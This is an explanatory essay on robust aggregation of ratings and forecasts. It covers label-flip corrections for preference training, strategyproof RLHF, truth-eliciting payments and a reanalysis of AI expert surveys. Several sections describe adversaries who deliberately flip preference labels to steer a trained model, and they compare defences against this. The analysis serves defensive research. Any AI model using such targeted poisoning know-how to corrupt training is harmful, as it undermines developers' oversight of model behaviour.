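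Finally, the model assumes that each item has one true answer. This is reasonable for labelling birds but less so for preferences, where someone who sincerely likes short answers when most people like long ones will look like a poor rater, or even a liar. The assumption suits expert forecasts even less, because each respondent answers only a few questions and the survey is meant partly to measure disagreement about extinction. Dawid–Skene weights would tend to reduce the influence of dissenters, so they are a poor tool for pooling such forecasts.

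### When most raters are adversarial

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, showed that an analyst can identify good items even if most raters are hostile and collude with full knowledge of how the honest raters behave. They aimed to select the best items, such as the top 10%, rather than label every item correctly.

The method assumes that honest raters broadly agree about which items are best. If a share h of the raters is honest, they form a group of that size with similar ratings. Colluders can form such groups too, but at most 1/h separate groups can be that large, or three if h is 30%. The analyst then personally rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group that agrees best with those ratings.

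In practice two raters may have no items in common, so the analyst can't compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead fill in the missing entries of the table of raters and items, requiring the completed table to have few distinct patterns of taste. They also require each rater's list of top items to have the same length. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

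When honest raters are a minority, the analyst needs ratings of their own. Colluders could copy the entire pattern of honest ratings but apply it to the wrong items, and the other ratings alone would not show which group was honest. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with Ann and Carl.

The guarantee also requires honest raters to make independent errors. When the analyst considers one item clearly better than another, honest raters must tend to agree, although each may be only slightly better than chance. The analyst must also assign items at random, which isn't fully possible on an open website if visitors write their own prompts.

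If there are as many raters as items, the number of ratings needed from each rater and from the analyst does not grow with the size of the dataset. Let h be the share of honest raters, q the share of items to select, and δ the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants, each rater must supply about 1/(q h³ δ⁴) ratings and the analyst about ln(1/(hqδ))/(q δ²). With h at 30% and both q and δ at 10%, that is about 3.7 million ratings per rater and 5,800 from the analyst. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. Their theorem proves that recovery is possible in principle, but these numbers are far too large for an ordinary rating project. The result is more useful in practice for showing that a modest set of trusted ratings can break a tie that untrusted data alone cannot, however much of it there is.

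### Correcting preference labels for random flips

Many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the analyst can't compare raters on the same items. The reward model can partly replace the missing raters, because it learns from all the other pairs and predicts what an honest person would choose.

Let Δ be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and σ(Δ) the Bradley–Terry probability that an honest rater picks A. Now suppose that each label is flipped with probability η (eta). The dataset can record A in two ways: the honest choice was A and nobody flipped it, or the honest choice was B and somebody did. Adding the two probabilities gives

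P(recorded A) = (1 − η)σ(Δ) + η(1 − σ(Δ))

With η at 10%, this probability always lies between 10% and 90%, however large the difference in scores. Suppose the reward model gives A a 99% chance and the recorded label is B. In ordinary training, that label pushes the score difference with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under the flipped-label formula, the strength is only about 0.07, because a flip is a much more likely explanation than an honest choice of B. The drawback is that an honest rater who contradicts a confidently wrong reward model also has little effect.

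Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use a different correction. They work mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. Its loss has the same form as a reward model's.

Write ℓ(y) for the ordinary loss on a recorded label y, and ℓ(1 − y) for the loss if the label were the opposite. Chowdhury and colleagues look for a corrected loss L whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the honest label. It must satisfy two equations, one for each possible honest label:

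(1 − η)L(y) + ηL(1 − y) = ℓ(y)

(1 − η)L(1 − y) + ηL(y) = ℓ(1 − y)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − η and the lower one by η, then subtracting, removes L(1 − y) and leaves

L(y) = [(1 − η)ℓ(y) − ηℓ(1 − y)] / (1 − 2η)

In the earlier example, A had a 73% chance, and the ordinary losses were 0.31 for the label A and 1.31 for B. With η at 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If A is the honest choice, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with no flips.

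The correction needs more data as flips become more common. Chowdhury and colleagues show that training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs, where η is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information. In one test they trained a small language model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels randomly flipped. The mean reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, which matched training on clean labels. But they gave the algorithm the flip rate. With real data someone has to estimate it, for instance by trying several values and checking which works best on held-out data.

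A single flip rate also treats careful and dishonest raters alike. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the flipped-label formula with the Dawid–Skene procedure to estimate each rater's reliability during training. Suppose the model gives B a 27% chance and a rater picks B. If the rater's estimated reliability is 90%, the label has a 77% chance of being correct, and training mostly follows it. If the reliability is 60%, that chance falls to 36%, and training leans towards A instead. RE-PO then updates the rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

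Cao and colleagues applied the method to four training algorithms and generally improved the models, by up to 7 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares AI answers. They also prove that the procedure recovers each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already predicts honest preferences perfectly. In practice, the model learns from the same labels it helps to judge, so if false labels have shaped its predictions, it may assign low reliabilities to honest raters.

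### Guarantees against chosen flips

The correction in robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. A rater answering strategically would choose which labels to flip. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs concern one company's product and a rater reverses all 100. The overall flip rate is 10%, but it is 100% on those pairs and 0% elsewhere. Correcting for a uniform 10% can't recover the true preferences about the product, because every label on those pairs is reversed.

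Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyse an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then sets the labels on a share ε of the pairs. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features. For n pairs, and leaving out constants, they bound the error in the estimated weights by

√ε + √(d/n)

More data shrinks only the part of the bound that contains n, just as it shrinks only part of the median's error in a contaminated survey. If the pairs vary enough in every feature, a condition called uniform coverage, the √ε in the bound becomes ε. A hundredfold reduction in false labels then reduces the part containing ε a hundredfold instead of tenfold. With the same reduction, an earlier bound by Mandal and colleagues that doesn't assume uniform coverage falls only about threefold, although it also covers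 an adversary who alters the features.

The guarantee does not require a special defence against false labels. Without the privacy protection that Zhou and colleagues also study, their estimator minimises the ordinary loss. A false label can only reverse a choice, so its influence is limited, like that of an answer on a bounded scale. But the constants omitted from the bound can be large. One is about 5 if scores can differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting the damage to a particular model. The same analysis shows that when someone chooses which labels to flip, robust DPO has a bias that no amount of data removes.

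Harm proportional to the share of false labels may be the best any method can achieve in general. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the optimal guarantees in two related settings with linear models have this form. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a guarantee of this form is also optimal for preference labels under uniform coverage.

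Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, obtain a similar result for a system that keeps learning as new comparisons arrive. If an adversary flips at most C labels over K rounds, the total loss compared with the best policy has one part that grows with √K and another proportional to C. The harm per round from a fixed number of flips therefore shrinks as the rounds accumulate, but it persists if the adversary flips a fixed share of the labels. The bound on the harm from flips is higher for cautious systems. It is 20 times as high for a system that optimises its average result in the worst 5% of cases as for one that optimises its overall average.

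*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, a defence against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In DPO with a linear score, flipping a label changes each training step by a fixed amount that depends on how much the features of the two answers differ. The analyst can therefore calculate this amount for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K pairs whose flips could do the most harm. It resembles a trimmed mean, but it selects pairs by their potential influence, regardless of which answer the rater chose.

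Yang and colleagues bound how far a model trained with any set of up to K flipped labels can end up from one trained on clean labels. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the defence. It requires a linear score and training that stays within a limited region, and K must be at least the true number of flipped labels.

They tested the method on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, using a simple model on fixed text features, and flipped 30% of the labels. This table gives the divergence of each trained model from the one trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference:

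| Method | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Flips aimed at a chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving from the start | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with that penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best method when labels were flipped at random, but by far the worst when an attacker chose which labels to flip. Its correction increases the effect of every recorded label on the model, including the false ones. With random flips, the extra effects average out because true labels outnumber false ones everywhere. An attacker can choose the flips so that the false labels all shift the model in the same direction.

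Trim-K also did slightly worse than no defence against the aimed attack, because it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. Combining it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much better, mostly because of the penalty, which reduced the divergence to 0.130 without any trimming. But the penalty made the results worse under random flips, and on clean data it alone caused a divergence of 0.069.

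The analyst also has to choose K, which is difficult for the same reason as choosing a maximum ε for a survey. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too small, but Trim-K discards useful honest judgements if K is too large. For example, deleting 48,000 pairs from the clean dataset, in which nobody had flipped a label, caused a divergence of 0.018.

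## When respondents gain by lying

A respondent who wants a particular result can tailor a false answer to the method the analyst will use to combine the answers. The method therefore affects both how much the respondent can gain by lying and how much damage the lie does.

### Exaggerating under a mean and a median

Suppose nine people put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 9%, for a mean of 5%. A tenth person believes the risk is 10% and wants the published mean to be 10%. An honest answer would raise the mean only to 5.5%. If the tenth person can guess roughly what the others will say, they can report 55% instead, which would bring the mean to (45 + 55)/10 = 10%.

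The other nine could respond by lying too. They all want a mean below 10%, so each would answer 0. The tenth person could then answer 100, and the mean would still be 10%. Nobody could then get a result they liked better by changing their answer. The published mean would be one person's opinion, and the data would not show what the other nine believed.

Taking the median gives the tenth person no reason to exaggerate. The median of ten answers is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, which is 5.5% whether the tenth person reports 10%, 55% or 100%. A low answer would only move the median further from 10%.

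Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a general version of this. The proof assumes that the possible results lie along a line and that each person has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have one ideal result and like other results less the further those are from it on either side. Each person reports only their ideal result. The median is then strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. Moulin also showed that every strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats respondents alike takes the median of their answers and a smaller number of fixed ballots, which the organiser sets in advance.

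The fixed ballots are useful when the number of respondents is even. In the example with honest answers from 1% to 10%, the person who believes 6% can answer 7%, which moves the midpoint from 5.5% to 6%. If the organiser adds a fixed ballot at 5%, there are eleven ballots and a single middle one, so answering 7% no longer changes the result.

Moulin's theorem concerns the result people want, which may differ from what they believe, so respondents can still gain by lying under a median. Suppose the person who believes 3% wants a headline figure of 20% because it might lead to stricter laws. Answering 20% instead of 3% raises the median from 5.5% to 6.5%, and they have no reason to answer higher. Lying is much more effective under a mean, where answering 100% would raise the result from 5.5% to 15.2%.

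### Paying for accurate forecasts

Organisers can also try to make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to Witkowski (2021). One common rule pays

$100 × (1 − (p − x)²)

where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 10% expects $91 if they report 10%, and about $71 if they report 55%. The exaggeration in the first example would therefore cost the tenth person about $20. That might deter someone with a mild interest in the result, but a campaigner or a company could easily value a higher published figure at more than $20.

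The rule also needs an event that somebody can check while the payment still matters. Nobody can collect a payment after human extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that an expert who can only be paid if a catastrophe doesn't happen earns the most by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. Distant events cause a milder problem, because at 5% interest a promise of $100 in 50 years is worth about $9 today.

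Lehmann notes that a scoring rule still gives respondents an incentive to be honest if organisers might check their answers, so organisers could ask about ten scientific studies and repeat only one. But this works only if respondents can't tell which answers won't be checked, and everyone knows that a forecast of extinction won't be.

### The Bayesian truth serum

If nobody can compare an answer with the truth, organisers can compare it with other people's answers. Dražen Prelec proposed the best-known method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and also predicts what share of the others will pick each option. A respondent who picks option k receives the score

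ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of respondents who picked option k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is this respondent's own prediction for option j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions, and the organiser sets its weight, α.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a survey asks a large group of experts whether they are worried about extinction. They all know that either 60% or 20% of experts are worried, and consider the two equally likely. A worried expert takes their own worry as a sign that it is common. They put a 75% chance on the higher figure and predict that 50% will say yes. An expert who isn't worried puts a 33% chance on the higher figure and predicts 33%. If everyone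 else answers honestly, the left-hand part of the score is:

| Answer | If 60% are worried | If 20% are worried | Average expected by a worried expert | Average expected by an unworried expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to score higher by telling the truth. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would instead give anyone who expects to be in the minority a reason to hide their views.

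The method relies on demanding assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about the group, and those who share an opinion must draw the same conclusions from it. The group must be large, and each person must expect the others to be honest. Lehmann reports that people in published datasets often start with very different beliefs, and that the method also has dishonest equilibria that reward respondents at least as well as the honest one. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

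In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the score, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With the statement about honesty, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the statement lowered the second figure only to 66%. These results are evidence that people respond to being told that honesty pays, but not much evidence for the formula, since the same statement might work without it.

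Strategic respondents are an even harder case. Lehmann's review covers models in which people care only about their payment, not about how the organiser uses their answers. A respondent who wants to influence AI policy falls outside these models, and Lehmann says such people require different mechanisms.

### Peer prediction and empty agreement

In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, respondents only have to give their own answer. The organiser uses each respondent's answer to predict another respondent's, and pays the first respondent according to how accurate the prediction is. In Lehmann's example, a journal editor treats a reviewer's approval of a paper as a sign that a second reviewer will probably approve it too. To make this prediction, the editor has to know what the reviewers believed beforehand and how they update their beliefs, which is rarely realistic.

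Honesty is an equilibrium, but so are uninformative strategies. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) defines these as strategies in which the report doesn't depend on what the person observed, such as always giving the same answer. If every reviewer rejects every paper without reading it, they always agree and can earn at least as much as honest reviewers.

People find these strategies in practice. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly, and Lehmann reports that the workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. A control group that received a fixed payment answered more truthfully. The design favoured the fixed payment, because coordination was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. Still, the experiment shows that a payment meant to encourage honesty can reduce it.

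A later remedy compares raters' answers across several items. When there are two possible answers, the organiser pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on the same item and subtracts the same amount if the rater's answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different item. Raters who always pick A match both times and earn nothing. Suppose two honest raters are each right 80% of the time, make independent errors, and see items where A and B are equally often correct. They agree on 68% of shared items and 50% of different ones, so each earns an average of 0.18 times the payment per item. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to more than two answers. They proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that strategies ignoring the items pay strictly less.

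*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects these payments to the labelling of AI answers, where a further problem would arise. The proofs assume that raters base their reports only on their own judgement of each item. If all raters instead picked the longer of two AI answers, their choices would always match on the same pair but only half the time on different pairs. They would therefore earn 0.5 per pair, far more than the honest raters.

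### Questions that a panel resolves

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler relative of these methods, in which forecasters try to predict other forecasters' forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends it for existential risks, where ordinary scoring rules fail. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions with known answers and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as a proper scoring rule did. Participants under either method did better than a control group with neither incentive. But the reciprocal scoring group had to predict the forecasts of a separate team of highly accurate forecasters, whom the researchers scored for accuracy. Lehmann notes that this gave participants a better reason to be truthful than if two ordinary groups had predicted each other.

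The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a similar idea for a few of its questions. Murphy and colleagues gave the panel's 339 experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The first version of the report presented these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario.

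Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out the problem with numbers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The panel scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average share the expert expects:

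0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The same expert should therefore answer 23% when asked for the chance of rapid progress and 36% when asked about the panel's vote. Readers also can't infer an expert's view of progress from the answer about the vote alone. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it unanimously, or may think that the panel will vote at random. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading the question.

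The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected the wording. Its researchers defended the question because they could eventually score it, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects their peers to say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate them. But titotal was right that the figure couldn't be read as a probability. It seems sensible to ask for the probability directly, as was suggested, and then add a question on the panel's vote that researchers can score.

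This design gives some protection against strategic answers. An expert who exaggerates the predicted vote will score worse if the panel votes honestly, and people may find it less embarrassing to answer candidly about other people's views. But experts are scored years after the headline they wanted to influence. The final vote also isn't checked against anything outside the panel, so panellists could vote in 2030 for the scenario that makes their old forecasts look accurate. A single vote among 339 would move the share by only 0.3 percentage points, but a coordinated group could move it further. The researchers also reported averages for this question so that the three shares would add up to 100%, but exaggerated answers distort averages more than medians.

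### Raters who want to steer a model

People who rate AI answers may want the trained model to share their politics or recommend their employer's products. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters have reasons to misreport their preferences once they understand how developers combine their choices. Ordinary RLHF can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Under this rule, voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival below options they like less.

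Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then choose the behaviour with the highest total value. In their example there are two raters and two features, which could be detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, while style B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Rater 1 can lie by labelling pairs as if they disliked warmth as much as they liked detail:

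| Style | Total value, both honest | Total value after rater 1 lies | True value to rater 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the developer's choice from A to B, which rater 1 prefers. In a more extreme example, one of many raters falsely claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values. The others each care mildly about what they want, so the liar outweighs all of them together. The total value falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

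Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved a limit on strategyproof methods, which completely prevent such lies. With k raters, any such method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value, or 10% with ten raters. Their proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule can produce three or more results and voters may have any preferences, the theorem implies that the rule can be strategyproof only by always following one fixed voter. Much of the total value is lost if this voter only slightly prefers their favourite to something that everyone else badly wants. The result also covers rules that involve chance.

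Moulin avoided the theorem by restricting preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, within limits. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. If a rater who likes warmth pretended to dislike it, the median weight for warmth could only move in the wrong direction for that rater, and exaggerating would not change the median's sign.

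In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from labels, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With n labels per rater and d features, the possible gain is at most of the order of √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the labelled examples cover the model's possible behaviours. Leaving out constants and a similar coverage factor, the bound on the loss of average value is

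√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The left-hand part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the right-hand part from errors in the estimated weights. With 10 features and 100 raters, the left-hand part is about 0.32. Each rater would have to supply a million labels to bring the right-hand part down to the same size. The right-hand part keeps its factor of k even if all raters have identical preferences.

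The left-hand part also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more raters join, which doesn't always happen. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike warmth, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.23, so a warm model would be best overall. But the median is −0.1, so the method would make the model as cold as possible, however many raters took part.

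Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof under certain conditions. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, they have no way to exaggerate, because each can cast only one vote per pair. The result assumes that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and that the model varies its answers according to their scores instead of always giving the top-scoring one. Real raters are also less consistent. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly pick it in 60% of similar comparisons, and could gain influence by picking it every time.

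They also analysed a rule that picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's preferences count only when the rule picks that rater. In theory the loss of total value has no limit because, as in the warmth example, a weak majority preference can override a strong minority one. On four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, the rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable value.

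*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts raters' weights over many rounds to give honest raters more influence or pay in the long run. Like Dawid–Skene weights, such a scheme gives less protection against a rater who is honest about most pairs and lies only about a few.

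## Reanalysis of surveys of AI experts

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI used none of these schemes for rewarding truthful answers. Its $50 reward didn't depend on what respondents answered. But the team published its methods and results in enough detail to work out how much false answers could have distorted the findings.

### What the cleaning could catch

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team first tested payment on two random groups of 1,003 people, offering a reward to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team decided to pay everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and someone who typed numbers without thinking could presumably have collected the same reward in less time.

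The 2,778 respondents include anyone who answered at least one question, and about 95% of them reached the end of the survey. Fake respondents are unlikely to have been a major problem, because the private links went only to published authors and hundreds of participants later agreed to be thanked by name. It is harder to rule out that real researchers joked, exaggerated or rushed.

Grace and colleagues list the changes they made before the analysis:

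| Rule | Mistake it addresses | False answers it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete probabilities that fall as the deadline gets later | Misreading or mistyping | Some numbers typed at random |
| For people caught by that rule, also delete sets of probabilities that add up to 100% | Splitting 100% between the periods | Almost none |
| Subtract 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000 | Giving a calendar year instead of a number of years | None |
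| Turn "10%" into 10 and "<20" into 20 | Wrong format | None |
| Turn "never" or "infinity" into 100,000,000 years | None, since the answer is valid | None |

The rule about totals of 100% is meant to catch people who misunderstood the question. Someone asked for the chance of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years might answer 50%, 30% and 20% because they think they should divide 100% between three separate periods. On the next question, the same person might answer 20%, 30% and 50%. Those numbers rise, so they pass the first check, but they probably come from the same misunderstanding. Seven people gave answers of this kind.

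The first rule affected 196 people, or 7% of respondents. It could also catch someone who typed at random, because three different random numbers come out in rising order only one time in six. But answers of 100, 100 and 100 would pass, as would any plausible lie. The rule deletes only a respondent's answers to the timing question, so if the same person typed a random number for the risk of extinction, that number stayed in the data.

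Cleaning can also distort honest answers. It would have changed a sincere estimate that a task would take 2,500 years to 477. Such errors are probably rare, and correcting the more common mistake justifies them. None of the listed rules uses an attention check or a minimum completion time.

### A few answers of "never"

The survey asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, which it called full automation of labour. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and reported both the mean and the median number of years. The two are extraordinarily far apart:

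| Chance of full automation | Median answer | Mean answer | "Never" answers needed to produce the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 years | 508,000 years | 2 |
| 50% | 70 years | 784,000 years | 3 |
| 90% | 100 years | 1,010,000 years | 4 |

The last column is an inference from the means. The full automation question had 774 respondents, and about half of them, or 387, gave a number of years. A single "never", coded as 100 million years, therefore adds about 258,000 years to the mean. Three add about 775,000 years, which is very close to the mean for a 50% chance, so fewer than 1% of the answers would be enough to produce that mean even though a typical forecast was 70 years.

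Those answers may well have been sincere, since some people believe that certain jobs will always need a human. If the inferred counts are right, "never" answers also become more common as the probability rises, as they would if one person expected the chance to reach 50% eventually but never 90%. Someone joking would more likely have typed "never" three times. This is only weak evidence, and the mean would be the same whether or not the answers were sincere.

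The mean also depends on the arbitrary number of years the analysts chose to represent "never". Three such answers would have added about 7,750 years to the mean if the analysts had coded "never" as one million years, and about 78 years if they had coded it as 10,000.

Respondents were asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20. Nobody can have answered "never", because one such answer among roughly 857 would have raised the mean above 116,000 years. A single answer of about a million years could account for most of the mean.

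Grace and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging respondents' probabilities for each year instead of averaging the years. In the average for 2100, someone who answered "never" contributes a probability of 0, as does someone who expects automation to take 10,000 years. The size of the number used to code "never" therefore hardly matters, and Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to it.

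Three answers of "never" among the 774 respondents lower the pooled curve by about 0.2 percentage points where it reaches 50%. How far this moves the date depends on how steep the curve is. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the curve for full automation reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. (Grace and colleagues put the 50% date at 2116.) If the curve flattens steadily, the three answers delay the 50% date by between a few months and five years, and the 80% date by about eight years or more. Averaging probabilities therefore limits the effect of such answers much better in the middle of the forecast than at its far end.

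### Where the mean and median curves part

Adamczewski recommends taking the median of the curves instead of the average, but has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The main attraction is convenience, because an analyst gets the same curve by taking the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. For example, if half of the respondents have reached a 50% probability by 2073, then 50% is the median probability for 2073, and 2073 is the median year for a 50% probability. Averages don't have this property, as the 784,000-year figure shows.

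The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone examined. The raw answers from the people who gave probabilities for full automation show how it begins:

| Deadline | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| Within 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
| Within 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

For early deadlines, most people give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises the mean. By 2080 to 2100, the fitted curves fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200, the median is above the mean. By 2500, most people's curves are close to 100%, but a minority still doubt that full automation will ever happen, which lowers the mean.

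False answers can distort the mean most at the earliest and latest dates. If 5% of the answers for the ten-year deadline were jokes of 100%, the mean of the honest answers would be about 1%, compared with 6% for all answers. At late dates, jokes of "never" distort the mean more. Neither kind of joke affects the median much, except in years when opinion is split into two clusters. In those years, a few false answers could change the median probability a lot. The median date for a 50% chance would change less, because the median curve is steep at that point.

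Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. The effect of these choices is large:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Even without deliberately false answers, the 80% date can be 2103, 2110 or 2843, depending on which question the analyst uses and how they pool the answers. These choices can affect the date far more than a small share of joke answers.

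Pooling odds wasn't a practical alternative, because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme values and found that the ordinary average of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. The ordinary average therefore treats a forecast of 0.1% much like one of 10%. This limits the influence of joke answers, but it also discards information from anyone who really means 0.1%.

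The curve fitting distorts some honest answers too. A gamma curve can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and the original fitting method sometimes matched two and ignored the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers reached 99.98% by then. Adamczewski found that using a more flexible curve made little difference to the pooled result, so the distortion affects individual forecasts more than the pooled result.

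I think Adamczewski's most useful suggestion is to show the range of individual opinions. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Readers who see that range are less likely to put too much weight on a pooled date, whether or not the disagreement is sincere.

### Bounds on the extinction estimate

The extinction question had a scale from 0 to 100, so no single answer could do what a "never" does to a mean. The general version had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If lying had nothing to do with honest belief, the published figures limit the honest mean as follows:

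| Share of false answers | Lowest honest mean, if false answers were high | Highest honest mean, if false answers were all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| 2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 18.0% |

If 5% of respondents falsely answered 100, the mean of the other answers is (16.2 − 5)/0.95, or 11.8%. The calculation for 10% can't assume that every false answer was 100, because Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If more than about 7% of respondents had answered 100, the standard deviation would have been higher, even if everyone else had given the same answer. If 10% of the answers were false, those answers could average at most about 85.

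Even if every answer of exactly 100 was a joke, the mean of the honest answers would still be about 10% or more.

Another question tightens the limit further, if jokers answered consistently. The survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 respondents, the mean for this outcome was 9.0% and the median was 5%. One in ten gave it at least 25%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and 57.8% gave it at least 5%.

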